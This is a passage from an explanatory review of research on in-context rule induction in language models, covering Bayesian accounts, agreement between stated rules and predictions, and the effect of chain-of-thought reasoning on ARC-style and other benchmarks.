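An ideal Bayesian reasoner learns nothing from its own guesses. In the example, it could guess the labels of inputs 1 and 2 by drawing them at random from its probabilities, then predict input 3. Some guesses would raise the probability of "yes" for input 3 and others would lower it, but the average probability over many repetitions would still be 0.6. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether language models have it.

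One study gave language models a series of random results, such as 50 tosses of a biased coin, and had them continue it. It then checked whether their continuations drifted further from the observed data than those of a standard Bayesian model. The language models included Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

On coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 further results, but GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Models failed more often when they generated 100 results. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 also departed from the Bayesian model in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented medical records written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

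Long continuations are a harsh test because a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore rely mainly on shorter continuations. Their data were random draws, so the results may not carry over to tasks with an exact rule, such as list transformations.

The failures are evidence against the exact Bayesian account, but a model could still average over rules while giving them the wrong weights or updating the weights badly on new data. Any process that arrived at the weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and then averaged would give the same three "yes" answers.

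### When predictions do match a stated rule

In one experiment, GPT-4's predictions nearly always matched its stated rules, even when the rules were wrong. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) showed it sets of shapes that differed in size and colour, and it had to work out which shapes belonged to an unnamed class. For each rule, it went through 25 sets, stating its current guess at the rule before labelling the next set.

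For 34 rules built from words such as "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4's labels matched its stated rule for 96.3% of the shapes, although its final rule was right in only 44.1% of cases. Loo and colleagues argue that the simplest explanation is that the rule and the labels come from a common representation. But GPT-4 wrote its rule immediately before the labels, so it could instead have used the rule to work out the labels. The result is therefore little evidence of what GPT-4 would have predicted without writing a rule.

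High agreement with one rule would not rule out a mixture of rules either. Loo and colleagues ran a Bayesian program that labels shapes by averaging over many rules. Its most probable rule matched its labels for 90.2% of the shapes. They attribute the mismatches to a setting that allows for random errors in labelling. Averaging could have contributed too, because they took whichever label had more than half the total probability. Either way, a system known to average can agree with one rule about 90% of the time, because its probable rules usually agree with each other. Predictions reveal most about a mixture on inputs where those rules conflict.

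GPT-4's wrong rules also make it harder to tell following a rule from comparing examples. Some other rules in the experiment, such as "same color as another object", depended on the rest of the set. GPT-4 failed to find one of these rules, and its final answer was a list that included large circles, medium triangles and small circles that are not green. Loo and colleagues say it seemed to be stringing together features of earlier shapes that belonged to the class. A rule like this is little more than a record of the examples, but it can still describe the model's predictions accurately.

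### Predictions that shift when decisions do not

A model may have to consider a new kind of rule when the simple ones stop working. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how models' predictions and decisions respond then.

The inputs are the numbers 1 to 16, each labelled 1 or 0, and noise flips 8% of the labels. The simple rules give a 1 to every number from some threshold upwards, and the richer rules give a 1 only to numbers within an interval. In one history, a threshold at 4 fits everything except two labels at 15, and the number 16 has not come up. The number 15 may be an exception to the threshold rule, or the rule may be an interval that ends at 14. The exact probabilities are 0.21 for an exception and 0.71 for an interval. The number 16 is a discriminating input, because it gets a 0 under the interval rule but a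 1 if 15 is only an exception.

The model can accept a penalty to "expand", which means predicting with the interval rules as well. Its other options include recording an exception and waiting for more evidence. Whether expanding is worthwhile depends on the size of the penalty and the number of rounds left, and Li, Chen and colleagues calculated the best choice exactly.

The main comparison covered 13 versions of the open models OLMo 3 Instruct, OLMo 3 Think and Tülu 3, taken from different stages of training. The models had seven or eight billion weights and chose an action without writing any reasoning. At points where expanding was the best choice, their label predictions had moved towards the interval rule 53% to 65% of the time. Ten of the 13 never chose to expand at these points. The other three sometimes did, but their choices did not follow their predictions.

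Li, Chen and colleagues found that the models' predictions did not fit the pattern expected if they were already using the interval rule implicitly. A learner that gives some weight to an interval ending at 14 should change its predictions sharply above 14 and keep them the same for much lower numbers. The language models showed no sharp change at the end of the interval, and they also changed their predictions for numbers well below it. A learner limited to threshold rules would do the same, because it would move its threshold to account for the odd labels.

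But thresholds alone don't explain the predictions either. A learner that considered only thresholds would respond equally to odd labels whether or not an interval could explain them. The language models responded somewhat more when an interval could. With three odd inputs, this extra response was 9% to 43% of what the full Bayesian calculation gives. A Bayesian learner would show more than 80% of the full amount even if it initially gave interval rules a probability of only 0.5%. So the predictions fit neither a single threshold nor a Bayesian mixture of thresholds and intervals.

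Written reasoning helped the models weigh a decision, but it did not clearly help them notice when one was needed. When Li, Chen and colleagues told the models how much they would gain by expanding, Qwen 3 8B and two versions of OLMo 3 Think could weigh this gain sensibly against the price and the rounds left, provided they reasoned first. When the models were given only the history, only Qwen 3 8B finished its reasoning, and it became at most six percentage points more likely to expand when an interval was the true explanation.

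These results come from small open models on one artificial task, although a model with 32 billion weights also failed to base its decision on the history. Choosing to expand also differs from stating a rule. Nobody asked the models to describe the pattern, and a model that chose not to expand to the richer rules might still have described an interval correctly.

### What each account predicts for new inputs

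The three accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when the new input or the demonstrations change.

| | One rule | Weighted mixture | Similarity to examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input on which plausible rules disagree | The same rule decides every time | The output with the most total weight wins, so the answers may match no single rule | The nearest demonstrations decide |
| New input far from the demonstrations | As reliable as the rule itself | Less certain if the remaining rules diverge there | Less reliable with distance |
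| Extra demonstration that all plausible rules already fit exactly | No change | No change | Predictions change nearby |
| Can one short stated rule match the predictions? | Yes, apart from slips | Only where one rule dominates or the rules agree | Rarely, though a list of cases might |

A model can use different methods for different tasks. In Ma and Xu's experiments, o3-mini usually found a rule for plurals, but when it judged sentences it often relied on matching examples, which is the simplest form of the similarity account.

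Much of the evidence is hard to interpret because changing the demonstrations also changes which rules fit them. When Li and colleagues replaced distant demonstrations with near ones, they may have helped the model compare examples, or made it more likely to find a rule that worked for the new input.

We could separate these effects by testing models on linear functions. Suppose we tell a model that the function is a straight line and show it either (14, 267) and (16, 307), or (−10, −213) and (4, 67). Both pairs determine the line y = 20x − 13, so a model that finds and follows it should answer 287 for the input 15 from either pair. Averaging the two outputs in the first pair also gives 287, but no weighted average of the outputs in the second pair can exceed 67. If accuracy over many such functions were much lower when the examples were far from the input, that would be better evidence that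 the model relies on similarity than the MIRAGE results, provided the arithmetic was equally hard in both cases.

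## Does stating a rule first make the answer better or worse?

If a model's predictions follow no single rule, having it write one before it answers might change those answers. This could fix some mistakes when the stated rule is correct and cause new ones when it is wrong, so the net effect depends a lot on how often the model finds the correct rule.

Let r be the share of tasks in which the model writes a correct rule. Let a be the share of those tasks that it then answers correctly, and b the share that it answers correctly after writing a wrong rule. Its accuracy is

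ra + (1 − r)b,

and writing a rule first pays off if this is higher than d, its accuracy in direct prediction.

On the lists of three numbers in *MIRAGE*, GPT-4o stated 41% of the rules correctly and predicted 68% of the outputs correctly. Even if it applied every correct rule without error (a = 1), it would need to get 46% of the other tasks right with a wrong rule to match that 68%. By contrast, on the linear functions that Liu and colleagues used, GPT-4-turbo consistently chose the right function when asked for a rule. If it applied its own rules as well as it applied the true ones, writing the rule first would raise its accuracy from 30% to 96%.

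### Sixteen models on nine datasets

Zheng and colleagues compared direct prediction with chain-of-thought prompting on 8,594 problems. They used 16 models, including Mistral 7B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and left out models trained to reason at length because those can't answer directly. They told each model either to answer without explanation or to reason first. Both prompts included the same demonstrations, which contained no worked reasoning.

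The table gives the average accuracy of the models on each dataset, in per cent.

| Dataset | Task | Demonstrations | Direct prediction | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | coloured grids | 2–10 | 10.01 | 7.50 |
| MiniARC | small coloured grids | 2–8 | 17.11 | 10.36 |
| 1D-ARC | one-dimensional grids | 3 | 41.30 | 34.93 |
| RAVEN | rows of symbols with one missing | 2 | 17.25 | 7.37 |
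| List functions | lists of numbers | 3 | 44.58 | 38.80 |
| SCAN | commands into action sequences | 5–8 | 62.79 | 60.04 |
| MiniSCAN | an invented language | 14 | 20.88 | 17.18 |
| COGS | English into a formal language | 10 | 19.73 | 14.88 |
| SALT | English into an invented language | 4 | 37.72 | 34.15 |

Direct prediction scored higher than reasoning on all nine datasets, by 5.10 percentage points on average. The gap averaged 6.4 points on the four sets of grids and symbols and 3.7 on the four language sets. Reasoning still helped in 16 of the 142 combinations of model and dataset that Zheng and colleagues tested. The largest gain was 6.4 points, for GPT-4o-mini on SCAN. DeepSeek-V3 gained 3.4 points on list functions, and Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better with reasoning on three of the four language sets. No model gained on MiniARC, COGS or RAVEN.

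With the chain-of-thought prompt, models had to give "reasoning" but did not have to state a rule, so the experiment does not strictly test rule-first prediction. A model could lose points by reasoning badly without stating a rule at all.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 3 to 15 on list functions and COGS, and the advantage of direct prediction grew with the number of demonstrations. This is surprising if the models were using the extra demonstrations to work out a rule, because more demonstrations should make the rule easier to find.

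### Does reasoning push the demonstrations too far away?

One explanation Zheng and colleagues tested is the distance between the demonstrations and the answer. In direct prediction, the answer comes soon after the demonstrations and continues their pattern. Chain of thought typically puts 150 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) between them, which may make the pattern harder to continue.

In a test to separate the effect of the reasoning's length from that of its content, six models wrote irrelevant text before answering. They either recited one to eight Shakespeare sonnets or counted down to one from a number between 50 and 400, which took about 150 to 1,200 tokens. Accuracy generally fell as this text grew longer, except with the countdown on COGS, where models often refused to count down from 200 or 400.

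So distance seems to matter, although reciting a sonnet is also a second task, which may distract the model. But on MiniARC and COGS, the models did better after filler than after their own reasoning, even when the filler was longer, so something in the content of the reasoning must have hurt performance there as well.

In another test, Zheng and colleagues took the reasoning that a model had written, moved it in front of the demonstrations and asked the model for a direct answer. Accuracy rose substantially but stayed below that of direct prediction. This fits the distance explanation, but the test changed more than the order, because they had first used GPT-4o-mini to remove any final answer from the reasoning. Removing the answers may also have raised accuracy, since a model that has just reasoned its way to a wrong answer will probably repeat it. Putting the edited reasoning back in its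 usual place would show how much of the gain came from the order alone.

### Finding the rule and applying it

Zheng and colleagues then tested separately whether six models could find a rule and whether they could apply one, using list functions and MiniSCAN. In the first test, they showed the models the demonstrations and asked for the rule. In the second, they gave the models the intended rule and a new input, without the demonstrations, and asked for the output. On both datasets, the models were worse at finding rules (r in the formula above) than at applying them.

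*Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports a similar weakness with curves. After seeing a few points from an unknown function, the models were often less reliable at describing its shape in words than at predicting its values.

On list functions, the share of items on which a model could both find and apply the rule was close to its accuracy with chain of thought, as we would expect if it reasoned by finding a rule and then applying it. On MiniSCAN, the models did both on only 5.32% of items, but answered 16.65% correctly with chain of thought. At least two-thirds of these correct answers were therefore on items where the same model had failed to find the rule or to apply it.

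Part of this difference may come from the test itself. The models stated their rules in reply to a separate prompt that did not contain the new command. With chain of thought, a model can see which words the new command uses and concentrate on those, so it may find rules that it missed when answering the separate prompt.

A model can also state a wrong rule and still get the right answer by luck. Zheng and colleagues give a MiniSCAN example in which Qwen2.5-72B misunderstood a word that swaps two phrases. It wrote that the word stands for "flauw", a word in the output language, but its output was correct and did not contain "flauw", so it clearly did not follow its own rule. But the command contained only one word with a meaning of its own, so the correct output was a single word repeated several times. Swapping phrases made no difference, and the model only had to get the number of repeats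 right.

### Did implicit reasoning rescue the answers?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that chain of thought involves both explicit reasoning, which the model writes down, and implicit reasoning, which resembles direct prediction. To compare the two, they took each item a model had answered correctly with chain of thought and checked whether the same model had stated the correct rule in the separate test and whether it had answered correctly by direct prediction.

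On list functions, items with a wrong rule but a correct direct prediction were 7.5 times as common as items with a correct rule but a wrong direct prediction. On MiniSCAN, the ratio was 3.6. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that implicit reasoning often gives the right answer when explicit reasoning fails, and much more often than the reverse.

But the rule, the direct prediction and the chain-of-thought answer came from three separate runs. A correct direct prediction shows that the model can reach the answer without a chain of thought, but not that it did so in the chain-of-thought run. Suppose a model writes a wrong rule, follows it exactly and happens to get the right answer. If its direct prediction is also correct, this method counts the item as a success for implicit reasoning, although the chain-of-thought answer came from the written rule.

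The ratios could also be high just because direct predictions are correct more often than stated rules. Suppose that, among the items a model got right with chain of thought, its direct prediction was correct for 80% and its stated rule for 40%, independently of each other. Then 48% of the items would have a correct direct prediction and a wrong rule, and 8% would have the reverse. The ratio would be 6 to 1 regardless of how the model produced its chain-of-thought answers.

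The comparison also leaves out items where the stated rule and the direct prediction were both wrong but the chain-of-thought answer was right. Zheng and colleagues call their figures practical estimates because measuring the two contributions directly is not feasible at scale.

A small experiment in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) gives some evidence that reasoning can miss a pattern that direct prediction picks up. The experiment used functions in which f(y) = x whenever f(x) = y. When GPT-4o answered directly, its accuracy was only 21.4%, but it gave the correct answer a probability of 98.7% where the examples strongly supported this pattern. When it reasoned step by step, it missed the pattern and guessed among the outputs consistent with the examples. The paper calls this result "suggestive rather than conclusive" because it comes from one prompt template and few samples.

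### Hidden rules in games

If finding the rule is the main weakness, a model trained to reason at length might do better. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, using chess, Texas Hold'em, dice and blackjack. They gave models transcripts of play and asked for the rules behind them. Some were the game's normal rules, and the researchers had made up the others.

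In each of the 225 chess transcripts, four types of piece followed normal rules and four followed special ones, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Each piece appeared at least three times. In the dice game, one special rule made a roll with a prime sum beat everything else.

Most models identified more than 90% of the normal rules. On the special rules, the four models trained to reason (o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok 3 Mini) did worse than the four that were not (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok 2). For one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%.

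The experiment compares different models, so reasoning may not be the cause. The version of DeepSeek-R1 tested had 32 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. QwQ also had 32 billion, and Grok 3 Mini is a small model too. Size is a less likely explanation for o3's low scores, but o3 differs from GPT-4o in ways other than reasoning.

Jin and colleagues scored only the stated rules and did not ask the models to predict new moves or results. Their experiment therefore measures r, and cannot show whether reasoning made predictions better or worse. GPT-4o, one of the eight models compared, also graded the rules, by a majority of three votes. It compared each rule with the intended one, so a valid but unintended rule would count as wrong. There may be several such rules when a model sees as few as three moves.

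Jin and colleagues read through failed reasoning from three of the reasoning models. The most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things that are not numbers, such as card suits or chess pieces. This mistake accounted for 40% to 61% of the failures, depending on the model and the game.

The researchers then gave the reasoning models a template for proposing and checking rules, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. In chess and dice, this raised accuracy on several special rules by 20% to 40%. The reasoning models then did better than the non-reasoning models in most of the games, though the template and examples might have helped the non-reasoning models too. Because the reasoning models improved a great deal while still reasoning, the problem seems to have been how they reasoned.

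### Can a model reason for too long?

Jin and colleagues also argue mathematically that there is a best length of reasoning. They treat the model's belief about the correct answer as a point that moves a little with each step. The error after step k is

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ,

where γₖ is how strongly the model responds to the step, αₖ is how well the step addresses the right question, and εₖ is random noise. From this, they conclude that the expected error falls up to a certain number of steps and then rises.

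But under this formula, the expected error can fall and then rise only if the steps change on average as the reasoning goes on. If γₖ, αₖ and the noise vary in the same way at every step, the expected squared error follows Eₖ = ρEₖ₋₁ + c, where ρ and c are fixed positive numbers. With ρ = 0.25 and c = 1, an error of 100 falls to 26, 7.5 and 2.9, then settles near 1.3. With other values it may rise from the start, but it can't fall first and rise later.

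Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, show how too much reasoning can hurt even when every step is the same. They study a simple network that estimates the weights of a linear function from examples in its prompt. At each step, the network corrects its previous estimate. If w is the vector of true weights and ŵₜ is the estimate after t steps, the error is

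w − ŵₜ = (I − M)ᵗw,

where I is the identity matrix and M combines the correction that the network learned in training with the examples in the prompt.

Repeating the same correction can shrink one part of the error while enlarging another. Suppose at each step one part, which starts at 10, halves and another, which starts at 0.1, grows by 10%. After five steps, the two parts are 0.31 and 0.16, so the estimate is much better. After 20 steps, the first part has almost disappeared, but the second has grown to 0.67.

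Whether the error eventually grows depends on how many tasks the network trained on and how many examples are in its prompt. For noise-free training data, their formula gives the following minimum number of training tasks for each unknown weight.

| Examples in the prompt per unknown weight | Training tasks needed per unknown weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1.1 | about 38 |
| 2 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.4 |

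Long reasoning makes the estimate worse below these numbers. Above them, it shrinks the error to zero if there are more examples than unknown weights. Otherwise the error levels off above zero because the prompt does not contain enough information. A network trained on ten tasks per weight would therefore be stable with 0.5 examples per weight, overthink with 1.1, and be stable again with 2, so adding examples can make long reasoning worse before making it better.

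This theory does not explain why direct prediction pulled further ahead in Zheng and colleagues' experiment as they added demonstrations. In the theory, more examples can help or hurt long reasoning, and we don't know which applies to a language model. Each reasoning step in the theory also produces a new numerical estimate of the rule, quite unlike a chain of thought in words. Takanami and Pehlevan acknowledge that they studied only a linear learner, although they saw similar patterns in small networks with the softmax attention that language models use.

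Results from newer models suggest that reasoning models can make good use of many examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on arithmetic with altered rules, and the accuracy of GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano rose steadily as the number of examples increased to about 32. According to the paper, their written reasoning may have helped them work out the new rules, but this needs further analysis.

### When a rule does help

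Rules seem to help most when something checks them before the model uses them. On ACRE and MiniSCAN, GPT-4 had higher raw accuracy when it applied rules that Qiu and colleagues' search had already tested than when it predicted answers directly. Its accuracy with those rules was about the same on list functions and much lower on MiniARC. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, nothing outside the models checked their reasoning, and they did worse with reasoning than without it on both MiniSCAN and MiniARC.

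*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B in text games with hidden rules and found a similar advantage for checking. Qiu and colleagues' refinement loop was among the most reliable methods. ReAct, a general method in which the model alternates between thoughts and actions, significantly lowered performance on some tasks. Zheng and colleagues had also tried a single-prompt version of ReAct, which did worse than ordinary chain of thought.

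In *FALSIFYBENCH*, a model has to discover a hidden rule by proposing its own examples and learning whether they fit. Across the 12 models tested, reasoning models generally did better than ordinary instruction-tuned models, though none came close to the best possible performance. Models that tried to prove their own hypotheses wrong did better than those that looked for confirmation. This result is the opposite of what Jin and colleagues found with models that had to work from a fixed transcript, but it too comes from comparing different models.

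On tasks with images, *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) found that models that stated rules more accurately also gave more accurate answers. The paper treats this as evidence that better rules lead to better answers, but a more capable model may be better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that stating the rule helped.

### One model with more or less reasoning

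The success of reasoning models on ARC is the clearest reason to doubt that reasoning is generally bad for induction. In ARC Prize's tests, Grok 3 Mini, one of the reasoning models that did badly on Jin and colleagues' special rules, scored 16.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting, while Grok 3 without extended reasoning scored 5.5%. Its results for OpenAI's o4-mini are more informative because they compare one model at different levels of reasoning effort. o4-mini scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 41% at medium, though it stayed below 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at both. At high effort, it often failed to return an answer.

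Stronger models may have less to gain from additional reasoning. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and maximum effort. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at maximum. The model reasons at both settings, so the comparison measures only the effect of additional reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues come closer to that comparison by testing DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, two models of the same size from the same company. Unlike Jin and colleagues, they used the full version of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

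| Model and method | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct prediction | 27.52 | 30.80 | 21.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chain of thought | 15.44 | 14.00 | 8.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1, long reasoning | 28.86 | 24.00 | 27.56 |

Chain of thought roughly halved DeepSeek-V3's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned at much greater length, did about as well on average as DeepSeek-V3 did when it answered directly. Distance alone doesn't easily explain this, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote over 2,000 tokens on average, more than the longest filler in the earlier test. Training a model to reason may make up for much of the harm, though it takes a lot of computing. But the other two reasoning models in this test, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, averaged 18.68% and 13.51%, lower than all four models that answered directly.

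*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models with reasoning turned on and off, using tasks that involve the individual characters in a text. Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off, scoring 0.899 against 0.819 with one example and 0.952 against 0.886 with four. Gemma4-31B did four tasks nearly perfectly with either setting. The benchmark also runs its tasks without any examples, so it is not mainly a test of finding hidden rules.

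Turning off a model's reasoning may not make it predict directly. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and found that it still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on. An experimenter who wants a direct prediction from such a model also has to tell it to write only the answer, and check that it does.

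## When a reasoning model gives a rule with its answer, do the two match?

A reasoning model works on a problem at length before it answers, so when it gives a rule and an answer together, both can come from the same reasoning. Most experiments described so far used separate prompts for the two. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked reasoning models for both in one response and checked by hand whether the rule matched the answer.

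Beger's team took their puzzles from ConceptARC. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced ten puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", with three test grids per puzzle. Beger's team counted each test grid as a task, so their 480 tasks contain only 160 different rules.

The models were o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They received each task either as text, with the digits 0 to 9 standing for colours, or as images. They were prompted to find the rule, apply it to the test grid and return the rule followed by the finished grid, so the rule was part of the answer and not an extract from the model's reasoning. The main results come from runs at medium reasoning effort in which the models could write and run Python code.

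### Intended and unintended rules

The researchers sorted the stated rules into three classes: intended rules, unintended rules that fit the demonstrations but rely on another pattern, and incorrect rules that do not fit the demonstrations.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Claude stated this rule almost exactly. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects from smallest to largest, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits every demonstration, but Gemini's grid for the test input was wrong.

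The two rules can agree by accident. Suppose a grid contains four shapes of equal size, which from top to bottom are blue (colour number 1), green (3), yellow (4) and red (2). The intended rule removes the top and bottom shapes, and Gemini's rule removes the two shapes with the lowest colour numbers, so both remove blue and red. If green and red swap places, the intended rule removes blue and green, but Gemini's rule still removes blue and red.

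An accuracy score shows only that Gemini failed this task, and Gemini could have failed by misapplying the right rule. The stated rule shows that Gemini had found a different pattern, which depends on an arbitrary numbering of the colours.

Stated rules are even more useful when the grid is right, because the score then doesn't reveal a faulty rule. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude produced the correct grid, but its stated rule was to find the values that occur least often and return the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. Claude's rule and the intended one both give 5 for the row 2, 5, 8, but for the row 5, 2, 8 the intended answer is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5.

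### How often the rule matched the grid

Beger and colleagues also judged whether each stated rule described the grid that came with it, whether or not the grid was correct.

| Model | Match with text | Match with images |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.4% | 96.6% |

One member of the team judged each task, and the group discussed the ambiguous ones. They excluded tasks where the grid was missing or badly formatted, or the rule was missing or unclear, and did not report how many remained. They did not test whether independent raters would agree on these matches.

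Their other figures provide a check that doesn't depend on those judgements. If the models followed their stated rules, their grids should nearly always be correct when they state the intended rule, and much less often when they state another. The next table, calculated from the percentages reported for text, shows how often the grid was correct for each class of rule.

| Stated rule | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
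|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 96% of 275 | 95% of 221 | 77% of 276 |
| Unintended | 55% of 137 | 54% of 105 | 36% of 70 |
| Incorrect | 35% of 65 | 16% of 147 | 24% of 102 |

Claude's figures are lower partly because it wrote about 20 correct grids in a format that the scoring did not accept.

The most informative cases are the 61 tasks in which o3 stated an unintended rule and gave a wrong grid. Fewer than 2% of its grids failed to match their stated rules, so most of these 61 must have matched, unless many were badly formatted. A model can reach a correct grid without using the rule it states, but it is much less likely to produce the particular wrong grid that an unintended rule gives unless it used that rule or a similar one.

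### Correct grids with the wrong idea

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with unintended or incorrect rules, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on text puzzles can substantially overestimate how well models grasp the concepts being tested.

One model can also be more accurate than another without stating the intended rule more often. With text input, o3 solved 75.6% of the tasks and Claude 55.0%, but each stated the intended rule on about 57%. Without Python, raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its accuracy from 68.3% to 77.1%, while the share of tasks on which it stated the intended rule rose only from 53.5% to 54.6%. The share with an unintended rule rose from 21% to 28%. These figures come from one run per setting, but they suggest that the extra effort mostly helped o3 find more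 patterns that fit the demonstrations, whether or not they were the intended ones.

The comparison with people is less certain. The human answers came from an earlier study by Moskvichev and colleagues, who asked participants to describe a solution only if it was correct. For about 19% of the correct solutions, the description was missing, unclear or otherwise impossible to classify. Excluding these raises the human figure from 7% to 9%. If all of them had relied on an unintended or incorrect rule, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than the difference between 7% and 27%.

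There are no human rules for wrong grids, where o3 stated unintended rules most often (52% of its wrong grids with text). People may do something similar. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) fits programs to the wrong grids that people produced on ARC and finds that people often seem to have inferred a simpler rule than the intended one. The method can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so the study compares the results with programs fitted the same way to correct grids.

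People also worked from pictures, while the models in this comparison worked from digits. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. The digits seem to affect models' accuracy. In a preliminary test on ARC-AGI-1, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#", and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles has made models rely on the usual numbering, though unfamiliar symbols might also make a grid harder to read.

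Sorting rules by hand also takes judgement. When four raters independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time. Their average kappa was 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is high enough to trust a difference between 7% and 27%, but small differences between models could come from how the raters classified the rules.

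### Good rules and bad grids

With images, the models' rules were better than their grids.

| Model | Intended rule stated | Correct grid |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |

The model o3 stated the intended rule on about 11 percentage points more tasks than it answered with a correct grid, and the two groups of tasks overlap only partly. It stated the intended rule on 192 tasks but got the grid wrong on 94 of them. It also produced 42 correct grids without stating the intended rule. Judging o3 by its grids alone would therefore miss about half of the tasks on which it stated the intended rule.

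These 94 tasks also show that the reported match is looser than agreement as defined at the start. Applying the intended rule correctly to the test grid gives the correct grid, so none of o3's 94 wrong grids follows from its rule. These tasks make up almost 20% of the total, yet the raters found a mismatch in fewer than 3%. The raters left out badly formatted grids, but those were only a small share of the errors. The raters must often have counted a rule as matching when the model had misread the image.

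The researchers noted misreadings of the grid, such as a wrong size, a misplaced object or a wrong colour, in 49% of o3's tasks with images, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. A rule can describe what a model did to the grid as it read it, yet produce a different output from the model's answer when applied to the actual grid. This counts as a failure for anyone who wants to predict the model's answers from its rule. By that stricter standard, o3's rules matched its answers at most about 80% of the time on tasks with images.

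### Asking together and asking separately

A match of more than 90% does not necessarily contradict the earlier evidence that models' stated rules differ from their predictions, because the earlier experiments measured something different. GPT-3, for example, labelled strings correctly by rules it could not write down.

When a model gives both parts in one response, it first produces some reasoning z from the demonstrations D and the test input x. It then samples the rule h from

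p(h | z, x, D),

and the answer y from

p(y | h, z, x, D).

When a reasoning model gives a rule with its answer, the answer can depend on the rule, and both can depend on the same reasoning. When an experimenter asks for them separately, the rule comes from p(h | D) and the answer from p(y | x, D), so they share only the demonstrations D.

The two methods can give very different results for the same model. Suppose that a model settles on rule A in 60% of its runs and on rule B in 40%, always follows the rule it has settled on, and that the two rules give different outputs for the test input. If it states its rule and answer together, they match every time. If the rule comes from one run and the answer from another, they match only when both runs settled on the same rule, which happens in

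0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

of cases. The model never breaks its own rule, but almost half of the separate comparisons show a mismatch.

Real models do sometimes state different rules for the same task on different runs. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the text tasks, without Python. All three rules fell into the same class in only 54% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, and any two runs gave the same class 66% to 71% of the time. Some of this variation may come from the raters, who did not always classify the same rule in the same way. The figures also don't count differences between rules in the same class.

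A single stated rule is one sample of the rules a model might write. In the main text run, o3 stated the intended rule on 57% of tasks, but across all its text runs, it did so at least once on 86% of tasks.

The earlier studies, by Liu and colleagues and by Sherburn and colleagues, also differed in that their models answered without written reasoning. A model that reasons first can settle on a rule and work out its consequences before it commits to an output. A high match between rule and answer after reasoning is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would predict without it.

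Loo and colleagues found a similarly high match for GPT-4, which wrote each rule just before its labels. But the rule and the answer can differ even within one response. On one list task, Llama 3.1 405B gave an answer that differed from the output of its own function.

The order in which a model writes its rule and its answer doesn't show which it worked out first. In Beger's experiment the rule comes before the grid, but the model may have worked out the grid during its reasoning and then written a rule to describe it, which would also produce a match.

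### Newer models, asked separately

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, used separate prompts to test five newer models: Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. One prompt asked for the rule as a Python program. Others, each in a fresh context, asked the model to use the rule in a different way:

- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows the rule
- invent a new pair of grids that follows it
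- find an input grid that would produce a given output grid.

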